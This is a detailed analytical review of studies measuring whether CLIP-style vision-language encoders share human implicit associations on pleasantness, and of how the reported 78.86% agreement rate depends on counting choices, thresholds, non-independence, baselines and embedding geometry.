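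The flower result also suggests that models can learn such associations without captions. SimCLRv2 was trained only on images, yet it separated flowers from insects on pleasantness more sharply than the average CLIP-style model did. Steed and Caliskan propose that such models learn from what appears together in images. One of their pleasant items was "wedding". If White people appear in wedding scenes more often than Black people do, a model could place White faces closer to weddings without any text. They supported this idea with other researchers' analyses of image collections and did not train models on altered data to test it. These associations would still come from the training data, but counting words in captions would not detect them.

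### Newer encoders

No published study appears to have repeated the count on encoders released since August 2024, so the rate of 78.86% describes an older generation of models. Prominent newer encoders include Google's SigLIP 2, released in February 2025, and those from *MetaCLIP 2* (Chuang, Li and colleagues, 2025), released that July and trained on image-text pairs from around the world.

Several later results look similar but measure something else. *Melange* (2026) reports that 23 chat models that accept pictures matched human stereotypes in an average of 77% of their non-neutral answers (range 59% to 98.5%). A language model and further training also shape these answers, so the figures are weak evidence about the image encoder alone.

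Sun and colleagues also compared groups by both race and gender in the Sora videos and found differences that a single race figure would miss. European American men were much closer to pleasantness than African American men (d = 1.41), but European American and African American women did not differ significantly. Both groups of women were closer to pleasantness than European American men. These results come from one video generator and one encoder, so they cannot replace a count across many models.

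Sarridis, Kompatsiaris and Papadopoulos (2026), in *Scaling Vision-Language Models Is Not Enough to Mitigate Bias*, did cover the newer encoders. They tested 194 models from OpenCLIP, including 15 versions of SigLIP 2 and some trained on the MetaCLIP 2 data. One task was to tell blond from non-blond celebrities, and each model was scored on its accuracy for the combination of gender and hair colour it handled worst, typically blond men. This score shows whether a model relies on gender as a shortcut, but not which gender it associates more closely with pleasantness. The whole study ran on a single graphics card. Association tests need embeddings for only a few hundred pictures and a few thousand sentences at most, so a lack of computing power probably isn't what has prevented a new count.

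The newer encoders may give different results, at least for gender, because the developers of SigLIP 2 filtered its training data to balance the representation of men and women and to weaken links between gender and occupation. *SigLIP 2* (2025) reports how strongly the models tie random objects, such as cars, to one gender. One version of the original SigLIP matched such pictures with "men" rather than "women" more than 85% of the time, about 35 percentage points above an even split. The SigLIP 2 model of the same size deviated from an even split by 7.3 points. A model could lose its tendency to link cars with men and still place women closer to pleasant words, since the filtering did not target valence.

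## How much does the agreement rate depend on what is counted?

The agreement rate, or alignment rate, is the share of results that match the reference direction. The published rate of 78.86% depends heavily on which results are counted and how. Without the tests on objects, it falls to about 69.5%. If associating men, rather than women, with pleasantness counted as the human-like result, the rate on tests about people would drop to about 51%, close to chance. The published figure is also far less precise than a sample of 3,406 suggests.

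These recalculations use the counts, means and standard deviations in the paper by Ghate and colleagues, who did not do the recalculations themselves. Those described as estimates also assume that the effect sizes within each comparison follow a normal distribution (a bell curve).

### Objects raise the total

Eight of the 26 tests are non-social and compare flowers with insects or instruments with weapons. They supply 1,048 of the 3,406 results. If all 1,048 agree with people, the other 1,638 of the 2,686 agreements come from the 2,358 social results, a rate of 69.5%. The assumption that all 1,048 agree must be nearly right, because the average effects in the non-social tests are at least three standard deviations above zero.

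Ghate and colleagues do not give a rate for each comparison, but their means and standard deviations allow an estimate. For gender, the mean effect is 0.361 and the standard deviation 0.463, so zero lies 0.78 standard deviations below the mean. In a normal distribution, 78% of values lie above that point. The same calculation for all five comparisons gives:

| Comparison | Tests | Results | Estimated agreement |
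|---|---|---|---|
| Flowers, insects | 4 | 524 | 99.9% |
| Instruments, weapons | 4 | 524 | over 99.9% |
| Women, men | 6 | 786 | 78% |
| European Americans, African Americans | 8 | 1,048 | 67% |
| Young, old | 4 | 524 | 50% |

Together these estimates give a total of 77.3%, which is 1.6 points below the real count. The approximation is reasonable but slightly underestimates some of the social rates. It is least reliable for age, because those results probably don't form a single bell curve. Models tend to favour the young when the targets are names and the old when the targets are photographs. If every result with names agreed with people and every result with photographs disagreed, the rate would also be 50%, so a rate of 50% doesn't rule out strong associations in opposite directions.

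Race counts twice as heavily as age because the settings with text targets use three versions of the race test. This weighting has little effect on the estimated total, which would be 79% if the five comparisons had equal weight. The share of object tests matters much more. With the same models, the total would be about 85% if half the tests were object tests.

Ghate and colleagues describe the object tests as baselines. Such tests are useful as positive controls, which check that a method can find an association everyone expects. Sun and colleagues used people's ratings of OASIS pictures for a similar purpose before they measured social groups in generated videos. If a method failed to separate flowers from insects, researchers would have good reason to distrust its results on race. Passing the control makes those results more credible but not more human-like, so it should not raise the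 agreement rate.

The mix of text and photographs also affects the social rate. Twelve of the 18 social tests represent people by names or group terms, and the other six use photographs. The average effects agree with people less often in the photograph tests. A developer who wants to know how a model treats pictures of people would therefore need to count only those tests, and the rate would probably be lower than 69.5%.

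### Which direction counts as human

For gender, Ghate and colleagues count a result as human-like if women are closer to pleasantness than men are. An estimated 615 of the 786 gender results meet this condition. If the reference direction were reversed, only 171 would, and the overall agreement rate would fall by about 13 points to 66%. The rate for social tests alone would fall from 69.5% to about 51%.

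Leaving out gender has a much smaller effect. The total would stay at about 79%, and the rate for race and age together would be between 62% and 65%. The models would still agree with people more often than not on the remaining social tests, though mainly because of the race tests.

Human data give some support for treating women as the favoured group. Dunham and colleagues report that male and female participants both tended to evaluate females more positively, and that males moved in this direction with age. The adult men, however, had reached only neutrality. The average D score across all 57 women and 53 men is about 0.24 in favour of women, so the reference direction is right for the combined sample and describes women well, but it gives no usable prediction for men.

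A researcher comparing models with men would therefore have to leave out the gender tests, because an association near zero has no direction to match. Comparing models with Black test-takers raises a similar problem for race, because Black visitors to the public IAT website showed little or no preference. "Agreement with people" here means agreement with the average of a particular group of test-takers.

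The 13 points also depend on the order of the two groups, which the paper gives inconsistently. If the program put men first, as the list of stimuli does, the correct total under the study's own reference direction would be 66%. That order is unlikely, but anyone reusing the gender results should check it in the code that Ghate and colleagues released.

The five reference directions also give the highest possible agreement rate, because the average effect is positive in every comparison. A researcher who looked at the results first and picked the more common direction each time would have reported the same 78.86%. This isn't evidence that anyone did so, and human data had established the directions for flowers, instruments, race and age long before the study. But the rate alone doesn't show whether a direction was predicted or chosen afterwards, so the source and date of each reference direction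 matter.

### Where to draw the line

Any effect above zero counts as agreement, so 294 of the 2,686 agreements have an effect size below 0.2. Ghate and colleagues also report that 70.23% of results reach 0.2, and they describe these effects as "significant". However, reaching 0.2 does not make an effect statistically significant. Ono and colleagues explain that researchers conventionally call effects of 0.2, 0.5 and 0.8 small, medium and large, and judge significance with a permutation test.

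The effect size (d) needed for significance depends on the number of targets. With n targets in each set, random regrouping typically produces a gap of about √(2/n) standard deviations. The observed gap must be about 1.645 times that for a one-sided p-value below 0.05. With six photographs per group, as in Steed and Caliskan's sets for race and age, d must be about 0.95. With 25 targets per group, it must be about 0.47. An effect of 0.2 would be significant only with about 135 targets per group, and these would have to be independent, unlike several sentences about the same name.

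In Ono and colleagues' tests of language models, an effect of 0.59 was not significant with eight words per target set. But an effect of 0.57, measured after a correction for anisotropy, was significant with 32 names per set. A fixed threshold of 0.2 would count both effects.

A higher threshold lowers the rate much faster for people than for objects:

| Minimum d | All tests | Non-social tests | Social tests |
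|---|---|---|---|
| Above 0 | 78.86% | nearly 100% | 69.5% |
| 0.2 | 70.23% | nearly 100% | 57% |
| 0.5 | about 53% | about 98% | about 33% |
| 0.8 | about 39% | about 92% | about 16% |

The totals in the first two rows are published counts, and the social rates beside them assume that all object results meet the standard. The other two rows are estimates from the normal distribution and may be a couple of points too low. By the strictest standard, a large human-like effect is usual for objects but fairly rare for groups of people.

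None of these counts separates weak results from opposite ones. A d of 0.1 and a d of −1 both fail to reach 0.2, although only the second is evidence against the human direction. Schröder and colleagues note that the association test can confirm that a model has a stereotype but cannot prove that it doesn't. A nonsignificant result is therefore inconclusive, and counting it as disagreement would be wrong.

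A count with three categories avoids this problem. About 70% of all results reach 0.2 in the human direction, an estimated 15% reach it in the opposite direction, and the remaining 15% lie in between. If researchers dropped the results in between, the agreement rate would be about 82%, higher than the published figure. A stricter threshold can therefore lower or raise the rate, depending on whether weak effects are kept in the total or dropped. For social tests alone, the shares are about 57% in the human direction, 22% in the opposite direction and 21% in between.

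### How many independent results are there?

The 3,406 results are far from independent. Every model received the same pictures and sentences, and many models share training data. For example, the LAION datasets with 400 million and 80 million pairs are parts of the one with 2 billion, and the DataComp and DFN datasets are both selections from a larger collection called CommonPool. All the tests also come from only five pairs of targets. The usual 95% margin of error around 78.86%, about 1.4 percentage points in each direction, assumes independent results, so it does not apply here.

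Statisticians can estimate how much such overlap reduces the information in a sample. Temkit (2026), in *AMEL*, works through an example with chat models that gave yes-or-no judgements on 63 items. Repeated measurements produced 8,387 scores, or about 133 per item. Scores for the same item tended to be similar, and differences between items accounted for 6.6% of the variance. This share is the intraclass correlation, which is 0 if results from the same group are no more alike than any others and 1 if they are identical. The Kish design effect then tells how many times larger the sample is than an equally informative set of independent results:

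design effect = 1 + (average group size − 1) × intraclass correlation

In Temkit's data this is about 9.7, so the 8,387 scores carry roughly as much information as 870 independent ones.

The correlation is much higher in the CLIP results. Ghate and colleagues fitted a regression that grouped the effect sizes by comparison and modality setting. They mention 16 groups in the text, but the average group size of 170.3 in the regression output implies 20, which matches the number of combinations of comparison and modality setting. The variance was 0.463 between groups and 0.195 within them, so the intraclass correlation is 0.463 ÷ (0.463 + 0.195), or about 0.70. The design effect is 1 + 169.3 × 0.70, or about 120. The 3,406 effect sizes are therefore equivalent to about 3,406 ÷ 120, or 28, independent results.

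With 28 results, the margin of error grows from 1.4 to about 15 points, which gives a range from 64% to 94%. This range is rough, mainly because it is based on the correlation between effect sizes, while the agreement rate depends only on their signs. For example, two groups with average effects of 0.5 and 1.5 could have nearly the same share of positive signs.

However, a separate estimate based on the signs gives a similar answer. The agreement rates estimated for the five comparisons imply a correlation of about 0.17 between signs within a comparison. This is much lower than 0.70, but the groups are larger, averaging 681 results, and the formula gives the equivalent of about 29 independent results. The variance between groups is also uncertain, but halving it would only raise the original answer from 28 to 37, and doubling it would only lower it to 24. Allowing for the groups' unequal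 sizes lowers 28 to about 23.

If Ghate and colleagues had tested ten times as many models on the same 20 combinations, the formula would still give about 28, because the new results would mostly repeat what the existing ones show about each combination. Doubling the number of combinations, with the same number of models, would give about 57. Researchers therefore need new kinds of targets more than new models to learn how generally CLIP-style models share human associations.

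The margin of error depends on the claim. For a statement about only these 131 models and 26 tests, 78.86% needs no margin because it is a count. For a prediction about other models on the same tests, the margin depends mostly on how similar models with shared training data are. Even if all models trained on the same dataset produced identical signs, the 26 datasets and 26 tests would still give 676 separate results, and the margin would be about three points. The true margin could be larger because the datasets overlap. The 15-point margin applies to the broader claim that CLIP-style models agree with people on associations of this kind. It may be too small, because the five comparisons are well-known examples rather than a random selection.

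Temkit also shows how to calculate intervals that account for the grouping. It uses a clustered bootstrap, which repeatedly draws whole items at random and keeps all the scores for each. This can change the conclusion. For judgements on online comments, an ordinary test gave a p-value below 10⁻⁷, but the clustered interval ran from −0.23 to 0.01, which includes zero. Researchers could resample comparisons and datasets in the same way, although five comparisons are too few for a reliable interval.

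### What would chance look like?

The baseline for the agreement rate would be 50% if models that had learned nothing about people's associations produced random signs, but they need not. Suppose that the flower photographs and the pleasant pictures both contain more bright colours than the others. Any network that responds to colour would then tend to place flowers closer to pleasantness, and all 131 models might agree with people on that test. If a quirk of the pictures had the opposite effect, all 131 might disagree. The baseline for a single test could therefore lie anywhere between 0% and 100%, and an average over five comparisons need not be 50%.

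In an extreme case, such quirks would set the direction of each comparison at random, and every model would follow that direction in every setting. The five directions could then combine in 32 equally likely ways. In four of these, the total rate would be at least the published 78.86%: when all five comparisons match people, or when all but one do and the exception is flowers, instruments or age. A rate that high would therefore have a one-in-eight chance of arising by luck.

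If the directions of the 20 combinations of comparison and setting were instead all independent, 17 or more would match people by chance only about once in 780 attempts. The actual probability is somewhere between these two cases, because results for the same comparison are related but can reverse between settings. Luck is therefore an unlikely explanation for the whole pattern, but how unlikely depends on how independent the results are, which nobody has tested.

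The formula can also give a nonzero d when neither set of target words is biased towards one of the attributes, as Ethayarajh and colleagues point out. A count that accepts every positive d can therefore include such cases.

One study of CLIP-style models measured a baseline for the strength of associations, but not for their direction. In *Vision-Language Models display a strong gender bias*, Konavoor, Dandekar and colleagues (2025) compared 220 photographs of men's and women's faces with short descriptions of work and other activities. They measured how much closer each description was to one gender's faces than to the other's, and averaged these differences, ignoring which gender was closer. For the baseline, they mixed all the faces, split them into two arbitrary groups and repeated the measurement. Across four encoders, the average was 0.35 to 0.42 with the real groups and 0.19 to 0.21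 with the arbitrary ones.

About half of the apparent association therefore remained when the groups were meaningless. The exact numbers may be unreliable, because several of the paper's averages for types of work lie outside their confidence intervals. Still, the baseline is above zero when researchers ignore the sign of the differences, because random differences then cannot cancel out.

Shuffling the target labels would not give a useful baseline for the agreement rate. Swapping the sets X and Y in any division of the targets reverses the sign of the effect size without changing its magnitude, so the expected rate is 50% whatever the pictures look like. Shuffling tests whether the division into groups matters, but it can't show whether a difference comes from training or from something simpler, such as colour.

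Other controls could separate these explanations. The easiest is to run all 26 tests on untrained models, which have the same architecture as the trained ones but random parameters. Repeating this with many sets of random parameters would give a baseline for each test. In the settings that combine images and text, the agreement rate should be close to 50%, because an untrained model is no more likely to place a photograph near a suitable sentence than near an unsuitable one. In the All Image setting, similarities in colour or layout might move the rate well away from 50%.

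A stricter control is to train a model on the same images and captions, with the captions shuffled among the images. Any remaining agreement could not come from the words people attach to particular pictures. But complete shuffling leaves so little to learn that the model might resemble an untrained one. Shuffling only the pleasant and unpleasant words among captions of people would still let the model learn to recognise objects and scenes.

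Neutral target pairs would test the stimuli and the geometry of the trained models together. People have no obvious bias between chairs and tables, or between two arbitrary halves of the flower set. If 90% of the models gave effects of the same sign for chairs and tables, widespread agreement among models on race would look less remarkable. Enough neutral pairs would also show how large an effect has to be to stand out from the effects that neutral pairs produce.

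The rate also has a natural upper benchmark, which is the share of individual people whose own results go in the same direction as the human average. An IAT effect size gives a rough estimate of this share because it depends on how much people vary. An effect of 1.35 for flowers implies about 91%, and 1.66 for instruments about 95%. The website's versions with names imply about 81% for race and 92% for age. For gender, they imply about 88% among women and 54% among men. If these figures are weighted like the 26 model tests, with equal numbers of women and men, they average about 84%, or 80% for the social tests alone.

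For objects, CLIP-style models thus match the human average more consistently than individual people do, but for groups of people they match it less consistently. The comparison is approximate because each person's IAT result includes measurement error, while a model gives the same result every time. Still, it is more informative to judge the social rate of 69.5% against a range of 50% to about 80% than against one that ends at 100%.

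### What a report of an agreement rate should contain

Readers need enough detail to repeat the count with different choices. A good report would contain:

- the rate and number of results for each comparison in each modality setting, with non-social tests kept apart from social ones
- the reference direction for each comparison, the human study behind it, who took part, and whether the researchers fixed the direction before they tested the models
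- the shares of results that are clearly human-like, clearly opposite and too weak to classify, with the threshold used and with p-values for any claim of significance
- an interval that allows for shared targets and shared training data, with a statement of whether it concerns new models or new comparisons
- the rates for untrained models and neutral target pairs on the same stimuli
- every effect size, with the code and the order of the target sets

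Ghate and colleagues provide the averages for each comparison and setting, a second threshold, sources for their reference directions and public code. Their paper doesn't include separate agreement rates, a margin of error for the total or a measured baseline. Researchers could calculate the missing rates and margins of error from the existing effect sizes, and could measure the two baselines by running the same tests once more. Only the control with shuffled captions would require training new models.

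## Can the sign of a single test be trusted?

An agreement rate is a count of signs, so any error in the signs carries over into it. The sign of a single test on a CLIP-style model is fairly reliable for flowers and musical instruments, because the effects are large in all four modality settings. It is much less reliable for groups of people. A few added words in a prompt have reversed the sign in one model, and rare names or unusual pictures could do the same in others.

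### The choice of pictures and words

When Ghate and colleagues replaced the older attribute items with human-rated ones, the share of effects of at least 0.2 rose from 67.88% to 70.23%, a net gain of 80 results. Many more results could have changed, because gains and losses cancel in a net figure. The averages mostly kept their direction, but that is little evidence that any one model's results did.

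Rating the pictures controls for how pleasant they are, but not for what else they show. Nine of the 25 pleasant pictures show lakes, and only three have people as their subject (two of babies and one of siblings). The unpleasant pictures include two of Ku Klux Klan rallies.

The rally pictures could affect the race tests in either direction. A model might place them near White faces, because White people took part, or near Black faces, because their captions often mention Black people. If the two pictures were 0.1 closer to Black faces than to White ones, they would shift the gap between the groups by 0.1 × 2/25 = 0.008 in the human-like direction, since they are 2 of the 25 unpleasant pictures. Whether this changes a test's sign depends on the rest of the gap, which can't be worked out from the published effect sizes. Anyone with the code could rerun the tests without the two pictures.

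The babies should strengthen the association between young faces and pleasantness. If they do, removing them would make the All Image average, which already favours old people, favour them even more.

The word lists have similar problems. The pleasant word "brotherhood" might favour men, while "sweetie" might favour women. The unpleasant words include "terrorist", "murderer" and "genocide", which probably appear in web captions about some peoples more than others. Four of the 25 pleasant words are forms of "happy", so the list is less varied than its length suggests.

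The sentence around a word can affect the result as much as the word itself. *ML-EAT* reports that in one of OpenAI's models, adding "a picture that brings to mind" before each attribute word changed the race effect from 1.05 to −1.20, with the same portraits and words. Sentence templates may also have contributed to the reversal for race in the 131 models, where African American faces were on average closer to the pleasant sentences.

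Small sets of pictures also make a single test less reliable. *A study on the distribution of social biases in self-supervised learning* (2022), which ran all 39 tests in the full version of the image association test, reports that the test uses between 3 and 55 pictures per concept. At a significance threshold of 0.05, about two of 39 tests would come out significant by luck alone. *Privacy-preserving Object Detection* (2021) reports significant effects in some categories even for an image model with random parameters, which had learned nothing. Those effects must have come from chance or from simple properties of the pictures, such as colour. The researchers concluded that their results for combinations of race and gender were probably false positives, and noted that most sets held fewer than ten pictures.

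### Rare names can look unpleasant

People use positive words more often than negative ones, and word embeddings tend to place words of similar frequency near each other. A rare name may therefore end up near negative words even if nobody wrote anything unpleasant about a person with that name.

In *Negative Associations in Word Embeddings Predict anti-Black Bias Across Regions* (2022), Van Loon, Giorgi and colleagues tested this with 1.12 billion tweets from 214 US metropolitan areas. They trained a word embedding model on tweets from all the areas, then continued the training separately for each area with 500,000 local tweets. This gave each area a score for how much closer White names were to pleasant words than Black names were. The scores correlated at 0.23 with local people's average results on the race IAT.

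The correlation is weaker support for the test than it seems, because it depended on how often people mentioned Black names. Controlling for the Black share of an area's population only reduced the correlation to 0.12, but controlling for the share of Black names among all name mentions in the area reduced it to 0.06, and it was no longer significant. Four other measures of racial attitudes and segregation followed the same pattern. Three of them had initially correlated with the scores in the wrong direction, so that areas with more racial resentment, for example, appeared less biased in their tweets.

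Van Loon and colleagues' data support the conclusion that name frequency explains the differences in measured bias between areas. They don't establish the paper's stronger claim that the measured bias is entirely an artifact of the method, because the average score across all areas could still reflect what people write about Black Americans. The study also used an older type of word embedding and relatively little text per area, so name frequency may have a weaker effect in models trained on billions of captions.

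In CLIP-style models, rare names could explain why the age test shows a preference for the young with names but not with photographs. Ghate and colleagues note that their study did not control for word frequency. If rarity makes the models associate old people's names with unpleasantness, the human-like result for age in text might have little to do with attitudes to age. Four of the eight race tests also use names. The other four use group terms or photographs, so rare names do not affect them directly. Rarity also cannot easily explain the flower results, because the insect words in the original IAT were more common than the flower words.

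The frequency of the attribute words can cause a different error, which Ethayarajh and colleagues derive for GloVe and word2vec's skip-gram method. In these models, training sets the inner product of two embeddings. By their definition, a word is unbiased if it has the same inner product with "pleasant" as with "unpleasant". But the cosine is the inner product divided by the lengths of both embeddings, and an embedding's length depends on how common the word is. Suppose "rose" has length 10 and an inner product of 6 with both words, while "pleasant" has length 2 and "unpleasant" has length 3. The cosines are then 6/20 = 0.3 and 6/30 = 0.2, so the unbiased word "rose" appears to lean towards pleasantness by 0.1.

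If "wasp" has the same length and an inner product of 3 with both words, it leans by 0.05. The test then favours roses over wasps, although neither is biased. Ethayarajh and colleagues say the problem often goes unnoticed with gendered words because pairs such as "man" and "woman" are about equally common, but lists of pleasant and unpleasant words may not be. The proof does not apply to CLIP-style models, because their training adjusts the cosine itself. Frequency could still affect those models in other ways, for example if they have learned less about rare words.

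### How crowded embeddings distort angles

Cosine similarity works best when embeddings spread evenly in all directions, but in strongly anisotropic models they crowd together. Ono and colleagues drew 2,000 random embeddings from each of seven models and averaged the cosines between them. The average was 0.06 in word2vec, 0.82 in BERT and 0.997 in GPT-2, where nearly all embeddings point in almost the same direction.

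If crowding raised every cosine by the same amount, it would cancel out when the test subtracts one average from another. It can also distort the small differences that remain. To correct for this, Ono and colleagues use a procedure called whitening:

1. Collect a large reference sample of embeddings from the model, in their case up to 100,000 from Wikipedia text.
2. Compute the average embedding and subtract it from every embedding.
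3. Find the directions in which the sample varies and measure the standard deviation along each.
4. Divide by that standard deviation, so that all directions vary equally.
5. Run the association test on the transformed embeddings.

In an invented example with two dimensions instead of hundreds, the average embedding is (10, 0), and the standard deviation is 2 along the first axis and 1 along the second.

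| Word | Original | After subtracting the average | After rescaling |
|---|---|---|---|
| tulip | (12, 1) | (2, 1) | (1, 1) |
| wasp | (8, 2) | (−2, 2) | (−1, 2) |
| happy | (12, 2) | (2, 2) | (1, 2) |
| toxic | (8, 1) | (−2, 1) | (−1, 1) |

In the original space, "tulip" has a cosine of 0.997 with "happy" and 0.999 with "toxic", while "wasp" has 0.997 and 0.993, so the wasp counts as more pleasant than the tulip. After whitening, "tulip" has a cosine of 0.95 with "happy" and 0 with "toxic", while "wasp" has 0.60 and 0.95. The sign reverses, and the tulip now counts as more pleasant. All the original embeddings have a large first number, and the angles between them depend almost entirely on the ratio of the second number to the first. Whitening removes what the words share, so the cosines reflect their differences.

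Ono and colleagues chose ZCA whitening because it moves the embeddings as little as possible. This choice doesn't affect the association test, because other versions of whitening differ from ZCA only by a rotation or reflection, which leaves all angles unchanged.

### What whitening changed

The researchers ran the ten tests from the 2017 word-embedding study on each of the seven models, before and after whitening. Of the 70 results, 12 lost statistical significance after whitening, 10 gained it and 48 did not change in significance. Eight of the 12 losses were in race tests. In BERT, for example, all three race effects were significant before whitening and none was afterwards. Four of the 10 gains were in the tests on flowers and instruments, where people's associations are strongest.

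The most striking change was in GPT-2's result for instruments and weapons, which went from −0.87 to 1.05. Ono and colleagues count this as a gain because the original effect was not significant in the human-like direction. But the original effect was clear in the opposite direction, with a one-sided p-value of 0.9993. A researcher who used the original embeddings would have concluded that GPT-2 associates pleasant words more with weapons than with instruments.

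An agreement rate depends only on the signs of the results. In the full results, 12 of the 70 signs changed, seven from negative to positive and five from positive to negative. The number of positive results therefore rose only from 63 to 65, and an agreement rate would have moved only from 90% to 93%, even though about one sign in six reversed.

In most of these reversals, at least one of the two effects, before or after whitening, was weak or uncertain. Both were clear only in the instruments test in GPT-2. For race, all 21 effects were positive before whitening and 18 were positive afterwards. So clear effects in these models rarely reversed, but several became too small for their sign to mean much.

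It is also unclear whether the result with or without whitening is right. Ono and colleagues tested whether cosines matched people's judgements of word similarity. In GPT-2, whitening raised the correlation on one standard list from 0.26 to 0.62, which is strong evidence that it helped. But two of the seven models were trained contrastively, as CLIP is, and whitening gave them no significant gain on word pairs and slightly worse results on sentences. In one of these two, it also cut the effect for instruments and weapons from 1.47 to 0.15. That association is one of the most robust known in people, so its near disappearance is a reason to doubt that whitening works well in this model.

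The results also depend on the reference text and on a small constant that keeps the calculation stable, and the researchers varied neither. They recommend reporting whitened results alongside the original ones.

They did not test any CLIP-style model, so their results show that geometry can reverse a sign, but not how often it does so in the 131 models. One reason to keep the original cosines for CLIP-style models is that both their training and uses such as image search rely on cosines. GPT-2, by contrast, is trained to predict the next word, which doesn't involve comparing word embeddings by cosine. A whitened test might show more accurately what a CLIP-style model has learned about a group, but the original test is closer to how the model behaves in use.

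### The gap between images and text

CLIP-style models place images and texts in one space, but image embeddings gather in one region and text embeddings in another. Even a picture and a suitable word can therefore have a low cosine similarity. Most of this gap's effect cancels out in tests that combine images with text.

The cosine does not depend on length, so we can scale every embedding to length 1. The cosine is then simply the inner product, written with a dot below, and an average of cosines is an inner product with an average embedding. The numerator of d becomes:

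(mean of X − mean of Y) · (mean of A − mean of B)

Suppose X and Y are photographs and A and B are sentences. A gap that is the same for every photograph and every sentence then has no effect on d. Subtracting the mean of Y from the mean of X removes whatever all the photographs have in common, and subtracting the mean of B from the mean of A does the same for the sentences. The denominator doesn't change either, because adding the same amount to every target's association doesn't change their spread.

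The gap between image and text embeddings may not be the same for every picture and sentence. If one group's portraits lie 0.1 further along the line from the image region to the text region than the other group's, and the pleasant sentences lie 0.1 further along it than the unpleasant ones, the gap adds 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.01 to the numerator. If either difference is zero, the gap adds nothing. A shift of 0.01 could matter, because the average cosines between pictures and words range only from 0.12 to 0.18 in the model that *ML-EAT* examined. Researchers can measure both differences directly from the embeddings.

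The gap does matter for other comparisons. Because of it, raw cosines from an image-text test can't be compared directly with those from an image-image test, and a single attribute set shouldn't mix pictures and words. Whitening a CLIP-style model's embeddings would also mean choosing which average to subtract. Subtracting a single average over images and texts would leave the gap in place as a direction of very high variance, whereas subtracting a separate average for each would remove it. The two methods could give different results for the same test.

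### Do the scores repeat?

Researchers questioned the reliability of these tests before anyone applied them widely to CLIP. Ethayarajh and colleagues compared "door" with "curtain" and found that the sign depended on the choice of attribute words. "Door" was the more male word when they used "masculine" and "feminine", but the more female one when they used "man" and "woman".

Zhang, Sneyd and Stevenson (2020), in *Robustness and Reliability of Gender Bias Assessment in Word Embeddings*, scored 320 professions for gender bias using ten pairs of gendered words, such as "she" and "he" or "mother" and "father". With the cosine measure that the association test uses, only about a quarter of the professions leaned toward the same gender with all ten pairs. Even making a word plural could change the result. With "she" and "he", "surgeon" came out as male and "surgeons" as female.

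The pairs still measure something in common, because all ten agree for a quarter of the professions, whereas random signs would all agree for only about one in 500. Many professions probably have weak associations, whose signs would be unstable under any measure. A full association test also averages over several targets and attributes, which reduces the influence of any one word. But averaging does not help if the whole list leans the same way, as a list of rare names might.

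Du, Fang and Nguyen (2021) give better evidence for such tests in *Assessing the Reliability of Word Embedding Gender Bias Measures*. They trained each kind of word embedding model 32 times on the same text, changing only the random starting point. Most words received similar gender scores each time. Scores for related words, such as the eight that stand for "family", were also mostly consistent, although this varied with the text and the topic. Scores for rare words were more often unreliable.

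However, Du and colleagues found that different formulas for the score agreed poorly by their main statistic, even though the scores for individual words correlated at 0.84 to 0.92. They compared the cosine measure with the replacement that Ethayarajh and colleagues propose, and with a measure that counts gendered words among a word's nearest neighbours. Part of this disagreement disappears for CLIP-style models. When all embeddings have length 1, the cosine measure and the proposed replacement always give the same sign for a given pair of attribute words, because they differ only by a positive factor.

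The study of 131 models has no comparable test of repeated training. To avoid duplicates, Ghate and colleagues removed two models that matched others in dataset, architecture and number of training samples. These two had passed an earlier check for identical effect sizes, so they may have been separate training runs. If so, comparing them with the models they matched would have given a first indication of how often a sign changes by chance.

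Critics and defenders also disagree about how to view the large d that a tiny gap can produce. *ML-EAT* counts the ability to detect small gaps as a benefit of the test. A small gap that persists across pictures, prompts and training runs is a real property of a model. But a small disturbance can reverse a small gap, so smaller gaps need to be checked across more pictures, prompts and training runs.

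### Does the score measure pleasantness?

A test can give consistent results and still measure the wrong thing. Li, Yu and colleagues (2026) argue in *The Proxy Presumption* that researchers too often treat a geometric quantity, usually cosine similarity, as a direct measure of a social concept. They want separate evidence that the quantity tracks the concept, and their examples of the problem include the original word and sentence association tests.

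One of their two arguments for this is a mathematical proof that a model trained without labels cannot separate a concept from everything else in a text, because rotating the space would fit the data equally well. The proof does little to undermine association tests, because rotation leaves cosines unchanged and the tests use labelled examples of pleasant and unpleasant things to define the direction they measure.

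The other argument, which is harder to answer, is that an embedding represents the concept of interest together with many other features, such as topic and style, and the cosine adds up similarities in all of them. In an association test, the numerator of d therefore contains a part for valence and a part for everything else. The second part is zero if the two target sets, or the two attribute sets, match in all other respects. It can also be zero if the other differences between the target sets are unrelated to those between the attribute sets. But the pleasant pictures are mostly landscapes and animals, while many of the unpleasant ones show human bodies and destruction. The test would count any difference between two sets of portraits that follows this contrast as a difference in pleasantness.

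Li and colleagues propose several checks for a measure. It should separate groups already known to differ, which the tests on flowers and instruments do well. It should agree with other measures of the same concept, as the scores for generated videos did with people's ratings of pictures. It should not just follow irrelevant features such as brightness or word frequency, and it should add information beyond them. The word test in the study of tweets in effect failed a check of this last kind.

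For text, Li and colleagues also suggest having a language model rewrite each passage without the concept of interest, then subtracting the neutral version's score from the original's. For portraits, researchers could instead use pairs of images of the same person, edited to change only apparent race or age. Clothing, lighting and expression would then match across the two target sets, so any remaining difference would be much easier to attribute to the group.

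## Do models trained on different data show different associations?

Models trained on different data do show different associations, but it is hard to tell how much of the difference comes from the data. Ghate and colleagues found that models trained on the Conceptual 12M dataset had weaker human-like associations than models trained on most other datasets. However, this dataset is also among the smallest, and its captions contain no personal names. Studies that match the models more closely still find differences between data sources, but the pattern changes with the encoder and the measure. The best evidence comes from an experiment that changed the balance of the training data and kept the rest of the training the same.

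### A regression across dataset families

Ghate and colleagues fitted a mixed-effects regression to all 3,406 effect sizes. It predicts each effect size d as the sum of a starting level and contributions from the model's dataset family, architecture family, number of parameters and number of training pairs. Each combination of comparison and modality setting has its own starting level, because flowers give higher values than faces in almost any model. The influence of the numbers of parameters and training pairs can also vary between combinations. The contribution of a dataset family is "fixed", meaning that the regression assumes it is the same in every test.

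The researchers measured these shifts relative to Conceptual 12M because they expected its curation to produce the least bias. The coefficient of 0.351 for OpenAI's data means that d is on average 0.351 higher in models trained on that data than in comparable models trained on Conceptual 12M.

| Dataset family | Coefficient | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| DFN | 0.608 | 0.380 to 0.835 |
| CommonPool | 0.399 | 0.191 to 0.608 |
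| Merged-2B | 0.396 | 0.145 to 0.646 |
| WebLI | 0.387 | 0.149 to 0.625 |
| DataComp | 0.360 | 0.149 to 0.571 |
| OpenAI's data | 0.351 | 0.161 to 0.541 |
| LAION | 0.333 | 0.125 to 0.541 |
| MetaCLIP | 0.314 | 0.096 to 0.532 |
| YFCC15M | 0.233 | 0.025 to 0.441 |
| Conceptual 12M | 0 (baseline) | |

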